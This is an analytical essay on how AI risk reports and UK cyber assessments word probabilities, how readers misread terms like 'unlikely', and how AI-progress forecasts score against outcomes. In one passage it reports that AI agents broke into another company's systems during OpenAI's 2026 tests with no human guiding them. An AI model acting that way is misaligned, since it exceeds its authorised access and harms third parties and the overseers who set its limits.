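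The Panel's members also describe possible trajectories for AI over the short, medium and long term, again without odds, and without saying how many years each term covers. Their long-term trajectory includes self-improving agents and exponential acceleration. They use the word "possible" in the heading for these trajectories, but in the same chapter's main takeaway they write, without hedging, that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems".

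Other findings also change strength from page to page:

- In one chapter the members write that there are documented cases of AI deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections. In a later one they write that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and others contest this.
- In the executive summary, AI "may have reduced" the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings. In the body of the report it "can cut" this work by the same amount.

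If each finding had carried a grade from a defined scale, an editor could have searched for findings that appeared twice with different grades. Without grades, someone has to notice that "documented" and "contest" conflict, in a text that 40 people wrote in about three months. A defined scale would still not have settled how much deepfakes affected any election.

The members come closest to making their own forecast when they discuss AI agents. They cite a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If this continues, they write, agents will "soon" manage tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Readers can estimate what "soon" means. Going from four-hour tasks to forty-hour ones, about a week's work, takes a little over three doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. The members could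 have given this range instead of the vague "soon", so that readers had a conditional forecast they could check.

The two co-chairs made very different kinds of claims in the launch announcement, where officials might look for a simpler message. Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is compatible with any probability of such harm above zero, but it matters if developers have to prove that their products are safe, as drug companies do. Maria Ressa said that if the world stays on its present path, humanity "will fail to realize the gains" that AI promises. Her prediction is unhedged, whereas the report says only that the benefits depend on policy and institutions.

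In the same announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised thematic briefs as AI evolves, and it has since issued the brief on the break-in during OpenAI's tests. The announcement's title refers to risk factors for loss of control coming together. Like the comparisons in the July report, this wording implies that the danger has grown but gives no probability.

### British analysts' graded judgements

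The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, uses the yardstick's defined terms in its published assessments of AI. Its assessment staff combine classified intelligence with academic work, industry knowledge and other open sources.

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. The report's main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It also rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack, using a separate scale from minimal to significant uplift. Novices would gain most in social engineering (tricking people into giving away passwords or access). No group would gain more than minimal help in moving through a network after breaking in. A government could use these ratings to decide which defences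 to strengthen, which it could not do with a single probability for "AI cyber risk".

The analysts went further in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which came out in May 2025. Three of their judgements show what the yardstick adds:

- The development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is "unlikely" by 2027. On the yardstick this means 25–35%, so the analysts saw roughly a three-in-ten chance of it.
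- If cyber defences lag behind or stay the same, there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. This is a conditional forecast of between 40% and just under 50%.
- There is a "remote chance" that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, so there will "almost certainly" be a divide between protected and vulnerable systems.

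The last judgement can be checked for consistency, unlike one that uses "plausible". A remote chance is at most 5%, so the opposite is at least 95% likely, which is where "almost certain" begins.

The NCSC analysts are less consistent about fully automated attacks. They call them "unlikely", which means a chance of up to 35%, but write in the next sentence that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". A reader who remembers only the second sentence will think the analysts have ruled out full automation.

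Defining probability terms also can't make up for a vague description of the event. "Almost certainly" appears in five of the six key judgements of May 2025, and several of these would be very hard to prove wrong. One is that AI will continue to make "elements" of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. A single faster phishing campaign could satisfy it. The judgement about fully automated attacks is easier to prove wrong and therefore more useful, but its wording is also open to dispute. In 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems during OpenAI's tests, with no human attacker guiding them. Whether that was an "advanced cyber attack" depends on how sophisticated an attack must be and on whether a test that goes wrong can count as one.

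The analysts' oddest probability judgement is that "technical surprise is likely", which assigns a 55–75% chance to an event that nobody can define in advance. It makes more sense as a warning that the evidence behind their other judgements could soon be out of date. The UK government has confidence ratings for this kind of warning, but the analysts attached none to their judgements in either assessment. Readers therefore can't tell whether "unlikely to 2027", meaning 25–35%, rests on years of intelligence reporting or on an educated guess.

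The NCSC has since published projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). The report came out on 3 November alongside the agency's annual review, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. The review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), describes AI as "unlikely" to fundamentally change what hostile actors want but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

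Outside summaries did not reliably preserve the NCSC's probability terms. techUK reports that the NCSC expects criminals or states will "likely" use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. The News' article about the same review, *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*, uses "likely" in the headline and "highly likely" in the text. On the yardstick, "likely" means 55–75% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. Someone who relied on one of the summaries could be wrong about the probability by twenty percentage points or more, even though the NCSC had chosen its words from a defined list.

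### Why the intelligence analysts could give odds

The NCSC's analysts had an easier task than the scientists in several ways, so the scientists weren't necessarily just less willing to commit themselves. The analysts considered one kind of harm, cyber intrusion, and looked only about two years ahead. They left out influence operations, and in January 2024 they also left out attacks on AI systems.

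They were also mostly extending trends they could already observe. The NCSC expected the threat up to 2025 to come from improvements to existing methods of attack, by groups it was already watching. It also has a steady supply of cases to learn from. According to techUK, its incident team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the period covered by its latest annual review, of which 80 were nationally significant. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control or AI-assisted pandemics.

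The analysts' judgements of January 2024 hold only if there is "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms society. They said this assumption needed regular review, since a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and for the discovery of unknown software flaws. They did not say how probable a breakthrough was, which is the hardest question. Bengio and colleagues include dramatic acceleration among their plausible futures, so that probability is one of the main things they have to assess. If they had assumed that no breakthrough would happen, they could have graded many more of their findings, but they would have had much less to say about the risks that led governments to commission the report.

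The institutions also differ. The NCSC's analysts work for one government, their profession trains them to use the yardstick, and they publish a single agency view. The UN AI Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and no panel rule requires them to settle on a probability. The NCSC's analysts could also draw on secret sources, which probably helped them judge what attackers can do. But readers can't inspect those sources, and the published assessments contain nothing like the IPCC's traceable accounts.

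These differences explain less when the Panel and the NCSC write about the same subject. In its chapter on security, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives far more data on AI and hacking than the NCSC does. In CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known software flaws, the best models of 2026 succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 22.6% a year earlier. The developers of the Firefox browser, who used such models to look for flaws, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from typically 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But the Panel never says how probable it is that attackers will use these abilities to shut down a hospital or a power grid. The NCSC gives odds for similar events but shows hardly any of the evidence behind them. On cyber attacks, at least, the Panel had enough published evidence to try a few graded judgements over a short period, each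 with a confidence level and the reasons for it.

The table compares the main documents. For the two versions of the *International AI Safety Report*, the entries on defined terms refer to the opening pages, which introduce the approach and main findings.

| Report | Defined likelihood terms | Defined confidence levels | Numerical forecasts | Named evidence gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | None in the opening pages | None in the opening pages | No odds for the major risks in the opening pages | Open research questions and a chapter on differing views |
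| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | None in the opening pages | None in the opening pages | Yes, drawing on outside forecasting research | Yes, alongside findings |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | None | None | Yes, for the economy, from outside studies | Yes, in seven areas |
| NCSC, January 2024 | UK yardstick | None | Probability ranges, through the yardstick | One: how far AI-assisted defence will limit the threat |
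| NCSC, May 2025 | UK yardstick | None | Probability ranges, through the yardstick | No list, only a warning of technical surprise |

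## Do readers understand the terms as they are defined?

When the NCSC's analysts write "unlikely", they mean 25–35%, but the definition helps only if the minister reading the word understands it the same way. The "poets" among Kent's colleagues predicted that readers would not register defined meanings, and psychologists have since largely confirmed this in tests on thousands of people. Readers come closer to the intended meaning when the numbers are printed next to the word, but many still misinterpret it.

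### Reading with the definitions at hand

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range next to each term.

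When the text gave no numbers, readers' median interpretation of "very likely" was 86%, just under the IPCC's minimum of 90%. They were much further off on "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as at most 10%. Their median was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Having the table of definitions helped only slightly. Only 6% of the readers who had it gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the definition, and more than half gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely outside it. When the sentences included numbers, the medians moved to 90% for "very likely" and 17% for "very unlikely".

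Some of the misreading of the low-probability terms came from the test itself. To get enough sentences with "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the researchers rewrote four sentences, and some ended up with double negatives. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who misses the second negative will answer 90% instead of 10%. Smithson later reanalysed the data with Budescu, Broomell and Por and found that negative wording had made readers' judgements worse.

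A much larger study in 2014 found the same pattern. Almost 11,000 people in 25 samples read eight IPCC sentences in 17 languages, and in every sample readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC authors had intended. Budescu (2016) described the study to an IPCC meeting in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

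Half the participants in that study could open the table, and the other half saw the range beside each term. Showing the ranges doubled the share of correct readings for the extreme terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Across all four terms, the share rose from 27% to 40%, so most readings still fell outside the range shown on the screen. Budescu told SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some people may have let their own views of the climate influence their estimates, although they were instructed to estimate only what the authors meant.

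The IPCC's scale may also be harder to read than others, because its ranges overlap. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the US intelligence scale, whose bands do not overlap, on 924 members of the public, mostly Australians. Each person read sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. The study measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official band is 5–20%, would score 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together.

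| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Definition appears when the reader points at the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up definition had so little effect mainly because people ignored them. Only 47% of the readers with a link clicked on it, and those who did looked at the table for about two sentences in eight. A table of definitions at the front of a report therefore mostly helps its authors. They have to agree on what they mean in order to write it, which Kent's Board had failed to do, but most readers don't learn the definitions from it.

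### Could the definitions follow ordinary usage?

If readers won't learn the scale, it could be changed to match how they already use the terms. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built such a scale from the answers of the American readers in the 2014 study. They set the boundary between neighbouring terms where readers were equally inclined to use either. In one version, "very likely" begins at 65%, "likely" covers 45–65%, "unlikely" 15–45% and "very unlikely" 0–15%. When they checked the new ranges against the answers of British and Australian readers, 41–50% of best estimates fell inside them, depending on the version and the country, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's ranges.

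If an author who is 97% sure of something has to use the same term as one who is 70% sure, readers lose information where a government may need it most. Wintle and colleagues suggest instead reserving some words for the most extreme probabilities, though they warn that readers may struggle to tell more than seven terms apart.

How people interpret a term also varies with the subject. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, participants took "likely" in intelligence reports to mean 73% on average. In an earlier American survey by Budescu's group, the average for "likely" in IPCC sentences was 54%, even though the IPCC defines the word as a higher probability than the US agencies do. The samples and formats differed, so the subject may not explain the whole gap, but a scale fitted to readers of climate reports would probably not fit readers of AI reports.

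### Intelligence analysts

Even intelligence analysts, who use these terms in their work, do not always read them as official scales define them. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts on a training course how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, fitted eight common phrases, and compared their answers with those of 27 British analysts. On average, only 56% of the British analysts' readings fell within the ranges on the scale that UK Defence Intelligence then used. For most phrases, their readings were closer to the American scale than to the British one.

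The British analysts' best-fitting figure for "remote chance" averaged 17%, although their scale put it below 10%. The Canadians' averaged 23%, higher than their figure for "very unlikely". The standard deviation was about 31 points in both groups, and since no answer can be below zero, a few analysts must have given very high figures. The averages therefore probably exaggerate the typical reading. But a phrase that even a few trained analysts understand so differently is a poor way to report a small chance of a disaster.

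Researchers know less about how the ministers and officials who read the reports understand the terms. Wintle and colleagues treat the general public as a reasonable stand-in for them, because many decision-makers have no training in the official scales either.

### How "unlikely" directs attention

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still leave readers with different impressions. People asked to complete the sentence "There is a chance of a flood, because…" tend to give a reason why the flood might come, such as heavy rain, but when the sentence begins "It is unlikely that there will be a flood, because…", they tend to give a reason why it won't. Psychologists call the first phrase positive and the second negative. All the IPCC's terms for probabilities below 33% are negative.

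*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, on the effects of negative probability phrases such as "unlikely". In the second, 481 UK residents read either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They gave the two phrases similar probabilities, 24% and 19% on average, but 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event might not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

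The participants also imagined a television discussion in which one climate scientist used one of the two phrases to describe a temperature rise of 3°C. Of those who read "unlikely", 48% thought the speaker disagreed with the other scientists and 22% thought the speaker agreed. Of those who read "a small possibility", 22% thought the speaker disagreed and 47% thought the speaker agreed. This fits ordinary conversation, where people often say "that's unlikely" to someone who has just claimed too much.

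Another task shows why an "unlikely" outcome can seem implausible. Participants looked at a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, then chose an amount to complete a sentence. When the sentence used "unlikely", 60% picked a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% when it used "a small possibility". People who answered every question about the graph correctly picked such values just as often, so misreading the graph was not the cause. Many readers apparently use "unlikely" for things the evidence doesn't support at all, while an IPCC author can use it for something that happens in three model runs out of ten.

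The fifth experiment compared four ways of describing roughly the same forecast, all attributed to the IPCC, with 802 participants.

| Wording | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
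| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

A phrase can be negative even without "un-". "The likelihood is low", which the IPCC used more often than "unlikely" in its 2021 report, also led most people to think of reasons the event might not happen. Rewording the sentence with "likely… not" did no better than "unlikely".

Juanchich (2024) proposed positively worded replacements for the lower half of the IPCC's scale: "a small probability" for 0–33%, "a very small probability" for 0–10% and "an exceptionally small probability" for 0–1%. "About as likely as not" would become "evenly probable". The numerical ranges would stay the same.

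The wording's effect on what people do is less certain than its effect on what they focus on. In an earlier computer game by Juanchich's group, players were less likely to evacuate an area when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". But in the fifth experiment, readers were equally concerned about climate change whichever of the four wordings they saw. In the sixth, with 873 people, "a small probability" raised concern, but it had less effect, or none, on perceived agreement among scientists when the forecast went beyond what participants already expected. Similarly, an official who finds losing control of an AI system far-fetched may assume that scientists are divided about it, whichever phrase the scientists use.

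Positive wording also influences readers. In figures Juanchich presented, 91% of people would recommend a medical treatment with "a possibility" of working, but only 58% would recommend one with "a 30–35% chance". If the number is the fairest description, the positive phrase makes the treatment sound better than it is.

### Severity, context and translation

The meaning of a probability word can also depend on the event it describes. Budescu and colleagues cite Patt and Schrag, who found in 2003 that writers and readers interpret such words differently, depending on how severe the event is. For example, writers might choose a stronger word for a more severe event, and readers might discount it as exaggerated. Patt and Schrag suspected that such mismatches lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports.

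How readers interpret a probability term also depends on whether it refers to success or failure. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022), a research review, describes experiments in which people assigned higher probabilities to low-probability terms when they referred to a failure than to a success. In an AI risk report, "the safeguards are unlikely to fail" might suggest a higher chance of trouble than "an attack is unlikely to succeed", even if both describe the same event.

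Vague descriptions of events, such as a "loss of control" that experts define differently, can also change how readers interpret the probability word. In the 2009 experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level, although the severity of the events or another difference between the sentences may have contributed.

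Translation is a further problem for international reports. *Lost in translation*, which compared how the British and Chinese public read the IPCC's terms, found that British readings differed somewhat from the definitions, while Chinese readings differed much more and varied more from person to person. According to Dhami and Mandel, people who read the terms in a second language also distinguish less sharply between them. In the 2014 study, readings in different languages were more alike when the sentences included numbers. The UN AI Panel writes for governments that work in many languages, so it has more reason than a national agency to include numbers.

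### Do numbers suggest false precision?

The British intelligence analysts' objection is that figures make a rough judgement look too precise. This assumes that readers will take a number to be more exact than its author intended.

The 2009 experiment tested something close to this. Of the two groups with numbers in the text, one saw the IPCC's full ranges and the other saw ranges only 5 or 10 points wide. When readers gave their own lowest and highest values for "very likely", these were typically 23 points apart in the first group and 11 points apart in the second. Readers therefore noticed how precise the printed ranges were and adjusted their own. An author who is very unsure can print a wide range, and most readers will treat it as wide. Budescu and colleagues suspect that words alone cause the opposite error, because readers' interpretations often vary more than the authors' own opinions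 do.

Using numbers also doesn't seem to make authors less credible. Dhami and Mandel report that people initially found forecasters equally knowledgeable and trustworthy whether they used words, ranges or exact figures, and that in one study the public considered hurricane forecasts more reliable when they combined words with numbers. Most people prefer words when giving a probability and numbers when receiving one. Words also make it easier for forecasters to keep their credibility after a wrong prediction, which doesn't help the reader.

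A trial in one Canadian intelligence unit suggests that the resistance can fade. Between 2004 and 2011, its analysts tried adding figures out of ten to their judgements, so that "very unlikely" became "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that the staff at first feared the figures would look like scientific calculations, but got used to them and paid closer attention to their judgements.

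Numerical ranges may also lead readers to overestimate how much experts agree. Readers in the Essex study thought that 62 scientists in 100 agreed with a forecast of "10–33%", but only 42 with the same forecast worded as "unlikely". The higher figure is probably closer to the truth for an IPCC finding that many authors have approved, but it might not be for a disputed AI risk. If half the experts say 1% and the other half say 30%, a report that gives "1–30%" could lead readers to think that all the experts accept this range. Its authors would need to state the disagreement separately.

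### Wording for rare and severe harms

Defined words work worst for small probabilities. Readers tend to assign too high a number to terms for very rare events, as the averages for "remote chance" show, while negative wording encourages them to think about why the event won't happen. Two officials could read the same sentence about an AI-assisted pandemic, and one could overestimate the danger while the other dismisses it.

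Even a reader who knows the definition may learn too little. On the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it can describe a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. If the event would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 in the first case and one in the second. Different wording can't make up for that difference, so authors who have grounds for a narrower range should state it.

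The evidence supports writing "there is a very small probability (1–3%) that an AI-assisted attack will kill more than 10,000 people before 2030" rather than "a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is very unlikely". The first version defines the event, draws attention to the possibility that it will happen and puts the numbers where readers will see them. The range should include both ends, because readers in another experiment stayed closer to the intended meaning with "0–33%" than with "less than 33%". Authors who have no basis for a range can't use this format, and using a positive phrase such as "a very small probability" without a number would make the harm seem better established than it is.

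Most of this evidence comes from members of the public reading about the climate or foreign affairs. Juanchich and colleagues say that their findings still need to be tested on policymakers. Such a test could be small. Ho and colleagues needed only 61 analysts to find that an official scale did not match how its users understood the terms. A team writing an AI assessment could try its key sentences on a similar number of officials before publishing them.

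## Do things called likely happen as often as the scale says?

Authors can use "likely" exactly as their scale defines it and still be badly calibrated. Checking their calibration requires collecting many past forecasts and comparing them with what happened. Few organisations that advise governments do this. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence agencies, for example, don't track how accurate their forecasts are.

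### How to score a set of forecasts

The most direct check is a calibration curve. A researcher groups forecasts by their stated probability, calculates the share of events in each group that happened, and plots it against the stated probability. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the two are equal and the points lie on a diagonal line. A forecaster is overconfident if events given 90% happened only 70% of the time, and underconfident if events given 70% happened 90% of the time.

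The Brier score measures accuracy with a single number. It is the mean of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, and seven of them happen. Each of the seven adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the other three adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 2.10, so the mean is 0.21. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, even though the calibration is perfect, because the forecaster could not tell which of the ten events would happen.

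To separate these two skills, researchers split the score into three parts. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and is highest when half of them happen. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from events that didn't, and it lowers the score. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, and it raises the score. Here are three ways to forecast the same ten events:

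| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% for five that all happen, 40% for five of which two happen | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 90% for all ten | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more useful to a government.

### Forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts

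The Canadian intelligence unit that added figures out of ten to its judgements gave researchers a rare chance to score real government forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines reports that 15 of the unit's analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts then checked the forecasts against what had happened.

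The 1,514 forecasts that the researchers could score had a Brier score of 0.074. An analyst who gave every event the same probability, equal to the overall frequency, would have scored 0.24. In 94% of cases, the analysts put the probability above 50% for events that happened or below 50% for events that didn't. Their probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mostly because they were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes could reduce this gap to less than 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by treating every 75% as 90% and every 90% as a certainty.

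The analysts were most underconfident on questions that were difficult or mattered most for policy. Mandel and Barnes suspect this is because analysts have to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials. If the same is true of scientists who write for governments, events they call "likely" may happen more often than the scale indicates. But Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to adjust their forecasts to correct for underconfidence before studying their own records.

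A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no sign that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' good results. The analysts' earlier forecasts had explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while those of the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20%. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that the two results were not comparable. The follow-up used 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. The calibration was again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. Things these analysts called likely therefore happened at least about as often as the scale indicated.

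The researchers could not score every forecast in the first study. About a sixth had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might". About a fifth of the rest had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analysts had not described the event precisely enough. Both problems would be worse in the AI assessments, whose authors often write that something is "plausible" without saying what would count as it happening.

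### How much accuracy do words lose?

Even a well-calibrated forecaster loses information by replacing 72% with "likely". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured the loss using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers. The volunteers had answered 380 questions about world politics in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers divided the probability scale into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. They did the same for "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants each year.

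| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Original percentages | Brier score 0.153 | Brier score 0.093 |
| The seven bands of the US intelligence scale | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% worse | 236.1% worse |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% worse | 562.0% worse |

A few questions with very large losses raise the superforecasters' averages. On the median question, three bands made their scores 55% worse.

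Rounding forecasts to the midpoint of a band reduces the best forecasters' accuracy most, because they often give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. With three equal bands, the forecast becomes 16.7% and the error rises to 0.028, about seventy times as much. On the US scale, the forecast becomes 3% and the error rises only to 0.0009. Rounding to that scale loses little accuracy because its outer bands are narrow.

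For most forecasters, then, a good seven-term scale loses little, provided that readers know what the terms mean. Assessors who used only "likely", "unlikely" and "about as likely as not" would lose much more. But the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so Friedman and colleagues cannot say whether such fine distinctions are useful in forecasts that look several years ahead, as most forecasts of AI risk do.

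### Why are IPCC likelihoods hard to score?

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Some of the projections came from the IPCC's first four reports. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers accounted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. This is good evidence that the models work, but it tests their estimates of warming rather than how authors use the word "likely".

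Researchers generally need clearly described events and numerical probabilities to score forecasts, and most published forecasts lack them, according to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. The IPCC gives its terms numerical values, but many of its findings concern things that nobody will ever observe directly, such as whether 1983–2012 was the warmest 30-year period in 1,400 years. Others concern the end of this century or assume a particular emissions path. If emissions follow a different path, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong.

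The wide ranges are another obstacle. "Likely" is defined as 66–100%, so if 95 out of 100 "likely" findings turn out to be true, the authors have kept to the definition whether they privately believed 70% or 95%. A researcher could show that they were overconfident if fewer than about 66 came true, but could hardly ever show that they were underconfident.

The findings also depend on each other. If the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than estimated, the findings on heat waves, sea ice and sea level may all be wrong in the same direction. A hundred findings might then provide only as much evidence about calibration as a handful of independent ones.

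### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of AI milestones are easier to score, since many refer to published test results and have deadlines of only a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 were known. These are the probabilities that participants had given to four results in AI:

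| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI did better than either group expected on all four. But both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

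Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the trend. An assessment team that quotes experts on AI progress should therefore print the trend next to their forecast, so readers can see what the experts add.

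### The FrontierMath forecast

Bengio and colleagues quote a later forecast in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. It comes from a panel of 339 experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts gave an even chance that AI would solve 55% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the best score had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. AI seems to have passed the experts' figure for 2030 at least three and a half years early.

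The numbers being compared appear to refer to the same problems. Murphy and colleagues used Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, which exclude the much harder Tier 4, and the UN AI Panel's graph has the same label. Bengio and colleagues call these problems "undergraduate-level", which is misleading, since they state in their own technical notes that about half need graduate-level knowledge and another quarter are research questions.

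But the test changed on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five, leaving 295, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 128 faulty problems had wrong answers in the answer key, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the original 300. The 75% score that the experts expected by 2030 might therefore have been impossible.

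The 88% therefore probably refers to the corrected problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published on the day of the release, lists the top scores on the new version as 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, both by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It also reports higher scores across the board than on the old version, so part of the rise from 19% may come from the corrections. AgentWiki's *FrontierMath Benchmark*, a less reliable source, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 52% on Tiers 1–3, apparently on the uncorrected problems.

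On the corrected problems, AI has easily passed both of the experts' figures. On the original ones, a score of 52% would still be just below the figure for 2027. The corrected version is the fairer test, because the experts were presumably predicting how good AI would be at mathematics, not how many errors the problems contained. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by agreeing in advance on which version counts. For example, Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* counts the new version if Epoch AI updates the problems and they are of comparable difficulty.

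### One miss and a run of misses

Passing the 2030 FrontierMath figure in 2026 is surprising, because experts who gave 55% by 2027 an even chance must have given 75% by mid-2026 a lower one, probably much lower. But some events that well-calibrated forecasters call improbable do happen, so this result doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated. Similarly, the lack of an invasion in 1951 didn't discredit the Board member who had thought one likely.

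If forecasters' medians are well calibrated and the questions are independent, the chance that AI beats the median five times in a row is 1 in 32, and the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. A run of ten would therefore be strong evidence that the forecasters expected too little of AI.

AI milestones are not independent, which makes forecasts of them harder to judge. A single advance in training can raise scores on every mathematics test at once. Suppose each figure the superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament is the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one. The chance of all four results would then be about 3 in 100,000 if they were independent, and 2.3%, the chance of the least probable one, if they were as closely linked as possible. For the specialists, the corresponding figures are 0.2% and 8.6%. Bad luck is therefore a possible explanation for the specialists' results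 but an unconvincing one for the superforecasters'.

Later forecasts make bad luck a less convincing explanation. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey in which the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems.

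Other forecasters have done much better. In a survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results, among others:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
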